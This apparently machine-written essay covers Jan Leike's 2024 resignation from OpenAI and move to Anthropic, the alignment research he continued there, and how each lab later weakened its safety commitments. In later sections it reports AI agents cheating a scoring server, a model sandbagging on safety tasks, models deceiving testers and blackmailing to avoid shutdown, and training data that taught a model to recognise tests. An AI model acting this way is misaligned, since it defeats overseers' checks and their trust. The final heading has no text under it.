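# Jan Leike's 2024 move from OpenAI to Anthropic and the choice between AI labs

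## The resignation from OpenAI and the move to Anthropic

Jan Leike is a machine learning researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people who check them. In May 2024 he resigned from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he co-led a team working on alignment. He publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities, and less than two weeks after his last day he joined a competitor, Anthropic, to do much the same research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general AI models.

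The move raised two questions: whether it shows that some labs are better places for safety work than others, and whether a researcher who loses confidence in one lab should join another or stop working for labs altogether.

### The Superalignment team

Leike worked on AI safety at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in 2021, and by 2023 he was its head of alignment. On 5 July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist, announced a new team that they would lead together. Their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023), concerned superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, which they thought could arrive within the decade. Nobody knew how to control such a system. The main technique of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Leike and Sutskever expected it to fail once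 systems were far smarter than the raters, because the raters could no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

The Superalignment team set out to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by mid-2027. Leike and Sutskever added in a footnote that a solution had to include enough evidence and argument to convince other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had "secured to date" to this work over the same four years. Experiments on large models need many specialised chips, and teams inside a lab compete for them. Leike was pleased with the promise at the time, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a post that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

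### The departures of May 2024

The team lost one of its two leaders within months. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff revolted, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever never came back to work and no longer helped direct the team. Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share of compute.

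Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area) that was "both safe and beneficial". Within hours, Leike announced his own departure in a post that read only "I resigned". Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, also dates that post to Tuesday, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to 15 May. Time zones could explain the difference. Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May. He explained his resignation in a long thread on X on Friday 17 May, and some accounts, including Kahn's, wrongly date the resignation to that day.

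News that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team came out the same day. Kahn reports that the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. OpenAI said that it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams and that the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the reorganisation was under way while Leike still worked there and may not have been a consequence of the two resignations. It may have been one of the things he objected to, though he did not mention it. John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder.

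### What Leike wrote on 17 May

The blogger thezvi reprinted the whole thread in *OpenAI: Exodus*. Leike began by thanking his colleagues and listing his team's achievements. He said that leaving was among the hardest things he had ever done, because the problem was urgent. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be "the best place in the world to do this research", a judgement he was now withdrawing.

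Leike's central claim was that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" for "quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He did not name anyone or say what the breaking point was, but thezvi notes that Bloomberg reported Sutskever's exit was the last straw.

He then wrote that "much more of our bandwidth" should go to getting ready for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness (OpenAI's term for assessing catastrophic risks from its models), adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave), confidentiality, the effects of AI on society, and safety and alignment in general. He was "concerned" that OpenAI was not on course to get these right. Only one item on the list was his own team's speciality, and most of the others apply to models that a lab will release in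 the next year or two. His complaint was therefore wider than a research leader's grievance about an underfunded long-term project, and generous funding for superintelligence research would not have been enough to resolve it.

Leike was more guarded about his own team. He said it had been "sailing against the wind" over "the past few months", that it was "sometimes" short of compute, and that the research was getting harder to do.

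In the sentence that made the headlines, Leike wrote that "over the past years, safety culture and processes have taken a ..." He gave no example of such a product or of a process that the company had skipped. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-4o, the day before he resigned, and thezvi presumed that it was one of the products he meant. The sentence is the considered opinion of an executive who had worked at the company for about three years, but it is hard for an outsider to check because it mentions no particular decision.

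Leike ended the thread by telling OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI", meaning to take seriously what they were building, and to act with matching gravity. He believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, and he was counting on them to do it. He did not ask them to leave with him. Although he called building machines smarter than humans "an inherently dangerous endeavor", he did not argue that companies should stop trying to build AGI. He wanted OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company", a view that allows, in principle, for working at another company with the same aim.

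Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, who had left OpenAI in April, told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in its leadership. Both Kahn and The Decoder report that he was explaining his own decision to leave. The phrase often turns up in accounts of Leike's resignation, and some biographical sketches attribute it to him, but it does not appear in his thread. It is stronger than anything he wrote, since someone can disagree with a company's leaders over priorities and still think they are honest.

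### The 20% pledge

Leike did not mention the pledge in the thread either. The allegation that OpenAI broke it comes from Kahn's article of 21 May, which is based on six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and instead got a far smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team's requests down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

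Five of the sources backed Leike's account and said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. A sixth disagreed and said the team had faced it from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered mainly because its senior leader had lost a power struggle. But if the sixth is right, OpenAI was not giving the team what it had promised even while Sutskever sat on the board.

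It is unclear what would have counted as keeping the promise. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, 14 to 17 of the 20 percentage points would have come in the final year, so OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without yet breaking its promise. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023, which would have been a shrinking share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, suspected it might be quite little by 2027 and was puzzled that people thought it a big commitment. OpenAI had also promised the compute for the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected "many teams" to work on, rather than for the Superalignment team alone.

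The sources' testimony therefore supports a narrower charge than breach of contract. The team got much less compute than its members had been led to expect, managers usually refused its requests for more, and the company disbanded it with more than three years of the pledge remaining. That charge still damages OpenAI's credibility. It is consistent with Leike's remark about compute but goes well beyond it, and the additional claims rely on anonymous insiders.

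### OpenAI's reply

Altman quickly conceded the general point, posting that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and promising a longer response. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published it on Saturday 18 May, signing for both himself and Altman.

Brockman and Altman said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI and had called for international governance before that was popular. They said it had also laid the foundations for releasing powerful systems safely, citing GPT-4 as an example. They said its safety work had to increase with the stakes of each new model, and that it had adopted a "Preparedness Framework" the year before for this purpose. They expected future systems to take actions on users' behalf, which would require much new safety work, and they accepted that this might delay releases. They also promised to continue safety research "targeting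 different timescales".

In their statement, they did not answer the specific complaints or mention the compute that the Superalignment team had received, the 20% pledge, or the reasons for dissolving the team. thezvi compared the statement with what OpenAI had already said in public and found nothing new. The emphasis on "empirical understanding" and tight feedback loops suggested to Kahn that the company preferred testing the models it was building to working out how to make much more powerful ones safe. If he is right, part of the dispute was a real disagreement about method. OpenAI defended the reorganisation by saying that safety work does better spread through a company than in a silo, and Google and Meta have defended their own reorganisations the same way. Axios notes that critics consider a dedicated team the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

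### The non-disparagement agreements

Leike was unusual in saying why he left. By thezvi's count, seven safety researchers had left OpenAI in six months, including two the company fired over alleged leaks. Most said little about their reasons. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team and resigned in February, replied "no comment" when asked why.

On the day of Leike's thread, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported a reason departing employees had been quiet. OpenAI had been getting them to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. Acknowledging that the agreement existed also violated it.

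The way OpenAI paid its staff put pressure on them to sign. Many earned more in "profit participation units", a form of equity, than in salary. On joining, they agreed in writing to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose all their units, including those already vested (fully earned). A general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims, and Piper found that few employees had thought much about this requirement. But the release OpenAI gave them when they left also contained the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Even those who signed could sell their units only at events that OpenAI ran, and OpenAI could exclude them. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and estimated that this cost him at least 85% of his family's net worth.

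Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. A second Vox report cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider describes an April 2023 document with Altman's signature that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it sweeping powers. On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released past employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

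Under the exception, employees still could not criticise OpenAI if it had promised not to criticise them in return, and outsiders could not tell who these employees were. Later, the post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out how few people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

This limits what one can infer from the other departures. Before 23 May, people who left content and people who left alarmed but had signed a promise not to criticise OpenAI would both have kept quiet, so their silence was almost no evidence either way about whether others shared Leike's worries. Sutskever's warm farewell is a little more informative, since such a promise did not oblige anyone to praise the company, though people are often polite when they leave a company they helped to found. Leike posted his criticism on the first day after his employment ended, with nearly all of the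 sixty days left and six days before OpenAI withdrew the threat. He did not say whether he had signed anything. Unless he had private assurances, he was putting his equity at risk, which is a reason to think he meant what he wrote.

### The announcement of 28 May

On Tuesday 28 May, Leike posted that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission" (quoted in Lazzaro, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, 2024). Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) gives the date and reports that OpenAI formed a new safety team the same day.

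Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and by the time Leike joined in 2024, it was selling its own AI models in direct competition with OpenAI. Quartz notes that Anthropic had recently secured a $4 billion investment from Amazon and advertised its latest models, Claude 3, as better than OpenAI's GPT-4.

His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, all of which he had already pursued at OpenAI. Lazzaro thought the job sounded "almost identical" to his old one. In the post, Leike neither explained why he had chosen Anthropic nor compared it with OpenAI.

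## The research Leike moved to continue

The three research areas Leike named on joining Anthropic are parts of a single plan he had developed at OpenAI. He explained the plan in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

### The plan to automate alignment research

Leike wanted people to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, make sure they could trust it, and then have it work on aligning superintelligence. He did not expect people to solve that problem by themselves. The AI would first work out how to align a more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next model.

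Leike expected to automate the work one kind of task at a time, starting with engineering tasks such as writing experiments, running them and looking at the results. He thought AI companies would automate these anyway, because they needed to do so to make their models more capable. He saw an alignment team's job as automating the rest, such as deciding which experiments were worth running. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of all tasks, which could multiply the team's output a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Adding more automated researchers would only require more chips.

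Filan objected that an AI creative enough to do this research, and expert in how AI systems go wrong, might itself be dangerous. He asked what would be left for it to solve if people could already align it. Leike replied that most of the tasks could be small and self-contained, so the system would not need long-term goals of its own. He added that people could measure its dangerous abilities, such as telling coherent lies or copying itself out of the lab, and compare them with its usefulness. Filan countered that deciding what a four-year project needs next is not a small task. Leike answered that people could put the larger goal in the system's instructions and judge each proposal as it came. The plan therefore depends on people being able to recognise a good proposal.

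People may not be able to evaluate research done by AI systems. Leike told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback would break down for this work, for the reason he and Sutskever had given in their announcement. Nobody could read all the output of AI systems doing the work of millions of researchers, and reviewers would miss important bugs.

Scalable oversight is meant to help with this. Leike defined it as a set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. For example, one model might point out errors in code that another has written, or split a long task into parts that a person can check. These techniques usually rely on work being easier to check than to do. On some tasks, people will give wrong answers even with this help. For those tasks, the plan is to use weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from an unreliable supervisor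 and ends up performing better than the supervisor.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The Superalignment team published its main experiment on this idea, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. The team had a small model supervise a large one as an analogy for people supervising superhuman models, which did not exist.

The researchers had reason to think the large model might surpass its supervisor. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned, from the huge amount of text in its initial training, to tell whether code does what someone asked for. The supervisor then only has to bring out that ability. But the large model may also learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, since its training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels.

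The experiment began with the weak supervisor, a small model that the team trained on correct answers. They had it label new examples, some of them wrongly, and trained a large model on those labels. This was the "student". They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called that result the "strong ceiling". The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

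PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has made up 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, one that reached the ceiling would score 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would score below 0. PGR is a fraction, so it does not show the size of the gap. If the ceiling were 62%, a one-point improvement over the supervisor would also give 0.5.

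Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every setting, by a margin that depended on the task.

The best results came from 22 standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. The team then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

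Chess puzzles were harder. The PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it fell to almost zero with the smallest supervisors. Training in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, improved the chess results but did little for the language tasks. These stages are a small version of the succession of models in Leike's plan.

The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. It is the task closest to real alignment work, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT with models that make this prediction. The method did worst on this task. The PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, and going in stages did not improve it. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple reinforcement learning from human feedback "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". Leike had told Filan the same thing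 a few months earlier, and the result gave his view some experimental support.

That support depends on how closely the experiment resembles the real problem. Burns and colleagues pointed out that their large models had trained on text by people, who perform the tasks well, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. A superhuman model will have no such examples of superhuman work. It will also be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. Both differences suggest that the real problem is harder than the experiment. Calculating the PGR also requires correct labels for the ceiling, which nobody will have for questions that people cannot answer.

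Later theoretical work has begun to explain when the method fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a student's errors depend heavily on how accurate its supervisor is and how well the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training the student too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already found that when the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up its supervisor's mistakes.

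### Anthropic's 2026 study of automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that combined two parts of the plan by having AI agents research weak-to-strong generalization. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent Anthropic model. Each could write code, train models and submit its results to a server that returned a PGR, and they shared their findings on a forum. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction but otherwise let it choose its own ideas and experiments.

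The agents experimented on models much smaller than Claude. The supervisor had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had four billion. Both came from Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Burns and colleagues had done badly on this task.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour for each agent. In the invented example above, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would get 64.6% of the questions right, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would get 79.4%.

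The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so the 0.97 comes partly from selecting the highest-scoring attempts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like a practice set.

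Some of the agents' ideas were still good. In one method, which reached 0.75, the agent checked how well each of the supervisor's labels fitted the way the larger model internally grouped similar examples. It then discarded the half that fitted worst and trained the student on the rest. Wen and colleagues said the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

As a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the best methods to new tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code. They adjusted settings but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods scored about half that. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

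The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. According to the full report, the method had scored 0.78 earlier, though Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial therefore leaves open whether the best method would have worked on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues suspected that their way of getting the model's own judgements was too crude, and thought that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

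The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student model pick that answer without consulting the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted the correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

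The cheating matters more for Leike's plan than the 0.97 does. The researchers chose this problem because it has a single numerical score. People could recognise the cheating once they looked, but much alignment research has no such score, and an agent that exploited a flaw in people's judgement would be harder to catch. An agent might also hold back effort. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

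Leike is the last of the study's five authors. In machine learning, the last author is often the senior researcher who supervised the work, but the report does not describe his contribution. Jiaxin Wen and Liang Qiu are listed first. Some of the work took place in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers on safety projects. Another author, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, was also a main author on the 2023 OpenAI paper.

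In August 2026, Kirchner and Wen published a follow-up with Chen, but without Leike, called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The team set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of users, in small public models. For all ten, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The team does not treat this as a fair contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

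### Leike's position and views in 2026

Leike has had a senior role in this work at Anthropic, though accounts of his title differ. A March 2025 copy of his personal site says that he co-leads the Alignment Science team, which it describes as working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes him as leading the team, but in September 2026 The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gave that position to Evan Hubinger. The simplest explanation is that the two share it, so Leike was probably still one of the team's leaders in late 2026, though there is little evidence from those months.

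In January 2026, Leike wrote in a post on his Substack, *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models that had undergone a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people. Anthropic's later models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. OpenAI's and Google's models had improved as well. Leike was most impressed that simple changes to the training data were often enough to achieve this.

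He said this was alignment "on easy mode", since people could still read and understand what the models produced. He called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. His team had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, but had made little progress and could not firmly explain why. He still thought the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code, and even if it lacked judgement about what to study, it could try many things and people could sort through the results.

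A reader replying to the post doubted that this would work. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model might all make the same one, and every stage of research involves small judgements of this kind. Leike's suggestion of having models replicate the most interesting results would not help much if the copies shared the error. Adding more automated researchers therefore does not seem to answer the objection.

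Hubinger is less hopeful than Leike. Writing as evhub, he said in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models were mostly well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Eight months earlier, Leike had described a plan to hand the problem to AI, which Hubinger presumably thought too uncertain to count. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between theirs, arguing that models are becoming better aligned, but too slowly to match the higher stakes that come with their new abilities.

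### What the research required

Much of the published work did not need a frontier lab. Burns and colleagues listed as advantages of their method that it works with any pair of models and does not require expensive ones, and they released code. An outside group could have run the language and chess experiments on public models, though over a narrower range of sizes. It could not have repeated the test that gave the most discouraging result, because that test used ChatGPT preference data that belonged to OpenAI.

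The 2026 study was even easier to do elsewhere. The supervisor and student were public models, each training run took less than two hours, and many university groups could afford the $18,000 cost. The agents did depend on Claude, so the study needed a frontier lab to exist, but researchers can pay to use Claude without working for Anthropic. Only the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 needed Anthropic's own training systems, and it found no clear benefit. In the follow-up, each training run took about half an hour on one chip, and the agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run. Even a team as short of compute as Leike's was at OpenAI could have run experiments on this scale.

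In his January post, Leike described how Anthropic found very high rates of deception in early versions of Claude Opus 4 and greatly reduced it before release. With Opus 4.5, staff found and removed a set of training data that was making the model better at recognising when it was being tested. Outsiders could not have done either, because they didn't have the unfinished models or the training data. Work on unreleased models also has the most direct effect on the systems people use.

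It is unclear how much of this work depended on Leike. He credits a colleague, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work that reduced one serious problem, models taking harmful actions such as blackmail to avoid being shut down, to almost zero in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic would have had to check its models before release even if he had not joined. The plan to automate alignment research was public from 2023, so Anthropic's researchers could have taken it up without him, and the August study, which does not list him as an author, shows that his colleagues could continue it. He may have sped up the work by choosing its direction, recruiting people or winning resources for it, but the published studies give no way to measure that, so their results cannot simply be counted as benefits of his move.

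## Whether the move shows that one lab is better than another

Two days after Leike announced his new job, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that competition for AI researchers had mostly been about chips and money, with pay packages reportedly as high as $10 million. Since Leike's job had barely changed, Lazzaro inferred that a company's demonstrated commitment to safety might be starting to count in hiring too. Anthropic had gained the most from this so far.

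The Decoder stressed Anthropic's origins in OpenAI. Anthropic cofounder Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's head of safety, and his sister Daniela had led safety and policy there. They left with a group because they objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft got involved in 2019. On this account, Leike was following people who had reached a similar verdict more than three years earlier. But The Decoder also called Anthropic probably OpenAI's strongest competitor outside Google, so Leike had moved to a company with "shiny products" of its own.

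Six days before the announcement, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued from the resignations alone that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, he called the company arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI risk, because it had the best models to study, talented staff and immense resources. He reasoned that such researchers would give that up only if the commitment was clearly gone. He considered whether the Superalignment team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected this explanation because Leike and Sutskever could easily have switched to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

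Leike's new job both strengthens and weakens this argument. A competitor was willing to pay for the same research, which makes it less likely that the research had become pointless. But if Anthropic offered comparable models and colleagues, Leike gave up much less by leaving than Salib supposed, and a smaller disagreement could have been enough for him to leave.

### The inference from Leike's choice

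The argument that the move shows Anthropic to be better runs roughly as follows:

1. Leike knew OpenAI from the inside.
2. He was in demand and could choose among employers.
3. His new job was nearly the same as his old one, so the employer was the main thing that changed.
4. He therefore judged Anthropic the better place for this work.

To get from there to the claim that Anthropic *was* better, one must also assume that his judgement was reliable.

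Leike knew OpenAI well, but he knew Anthropic only through its publications, its reputation and what people there told him, so he mostly could not see its faults. He had misjudged an employer from outside before, when he joined OpenAI. The best reply is that he has since had more than two years to see Anthropic from inside, and was still there in 2026. His staying is better evidence than his arrival, though he may have had other reasons to stay. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which gives any employee who owns stock a reason to stay and to be discreet.

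Leike also had few employers to choose from, because few could offer enough compute for work on the most capable models and he had already left two that could, DeepMind and OpenAI. Since he chose Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI, the choice by itself shows that he preferred Anthropic to the remaining employers, not to OpenAI. However, twelve days is a short time to find such a job, so he may have had Anthropic in mind when he resigned. This is a guess from the timing, but if it is right, he did compare the two labs directly.

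Leike's move gave him new colleagues, new managers and presumably new pay, and he left a company where his team had lost Sutskever, its most powerful ally. A researcher might move for any of these reasons without thinking the new company more careful. Good colleagues and managers who approve requests for compute are part of what makes a lab a good place for alignment research, so the move may support the narrower conclusion that Anthropic is a better place for that work. But a company could fund an excellent alignment team and still be careless about security or about what it releases, and most of Leike's complaints about OpenAI concerned these broader issues.

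Leike's announcement did not compare the two labs, but his recent criticism of OpenAI made it reasonable for readers to do so. However, they had learned about OpenAI from his thread criticizing it, and he had published nothing equally detailed about Anthropic.

Finally, a lab can be better than OpenAI without being safe enough. The essay in which evhub expressed serious worry about future models began as an internal Anthropic document. In it, evhub thanks Leike, among others, for discussion and comments, and evidently saw no conflict between working at Anthropic and being very worried. A ranking of labs may be enough for someone who has already decided to work at a frontier lab, but a regulator, or a researcher who is unsure about working at any of them, needs to know how safe the best one is.

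### How much the move should change anyone's mind

An invented example shows how these objections affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose that before hearing of the move, someone thinks it equally likely that Anthropic is the better lab for safety work and that it is not. Suppose also that Leike, having resigned, had an 80% chance of joining Anthropic if it was better and a 50% chance if it was not. The second figure is high because he had few alternatives and other reasons to go. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Anthropic is better, given the move, is

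(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.62

The move raises the probability from 50% to about 62%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two chances, here 1.6. A reader who thinks Leike would rarely have joined a lab that was no better might put the second chance at 20%, and would reach a probability of 80%. A reader who puts it at 70% would reach 53%. Most of the objections above are reasons to raise the second chance. The calculation leaves out Leike's thread, which is separate evidence about OpenAI and probably stronger.

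More moves like Leike's would add some evidence. John Schulman, Leike's successor at OpenAI, announced in August 2024 that he was joining Anthropic. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, neither of which is a criticism of OpenAI. His move was hardly independent of Leike's, because the two men had worked at the same company and Leike's presence may have helped attract Schulman to Anthropic. If the moves had been independent, with the same invented probabilities, together they would have raised 50% to about 72%.

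Schulman then left Anthropic in February 2025, after about six months, to become chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. His departure partly offsets any evidence his arrival gave in Anthropic's favour, although people also leave good employers for jobs like that. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest in September 2026, The Next Web reported. With so few cases and so many possible motives, the companies' conduct is a better guide than their staff's moves.

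### Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment

When Leike joined Anthropic, the company had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had published in September 2023 and which was the first of its kind. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. In it, Anthropic made what appeared to be a binding commitment to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level for which the protections were not ready.

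Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund set out the company's reasons in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the declaration would trigger expensive measures. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

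Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It now presents stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model, as recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of a junior researcher, it will argue in detail that it has made the risks acceptable. Instead, it now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals that it describes as not binding.

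Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy had let it lower its protections if competitors did not match them. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

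The footnote does not settle whether Anthropic misled people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited him to hold it accountable. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken.

Leike has not said that the policy influenced his choice. But anyone who saw his move in 2024 as an endorsement of Anthropic's safety commitments was relying on a commitment that lasted less than two more years.

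### OpenAI's record after Leike left

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which Brockman and Altman had cited in reply to Leike. The team responsible for it lost its first two heads. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025. By April 2025 the company had spread the work across several teams under a committee. It had also disbanded Miles Brundage's team in October 2024, when he resigned as the company's adviser on readiness for AGI. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, so his criticism applied to Anthropic too.

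The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It also revised its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the revision overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained further for risky tasks. OpenAI said its safety practices remained rigorous.

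These events fit Leike's warning that OpenAI was not on course to get preparedness right. A reorganisation or a change of leader does not prove neglect, but shorter tests and a missing report are closer to what he meant by safety taking a back seat. Both companies weakened written commitments within two years of his move. Anthropic gave up the more important promise and publicly explained why.

### The incidents of 2026

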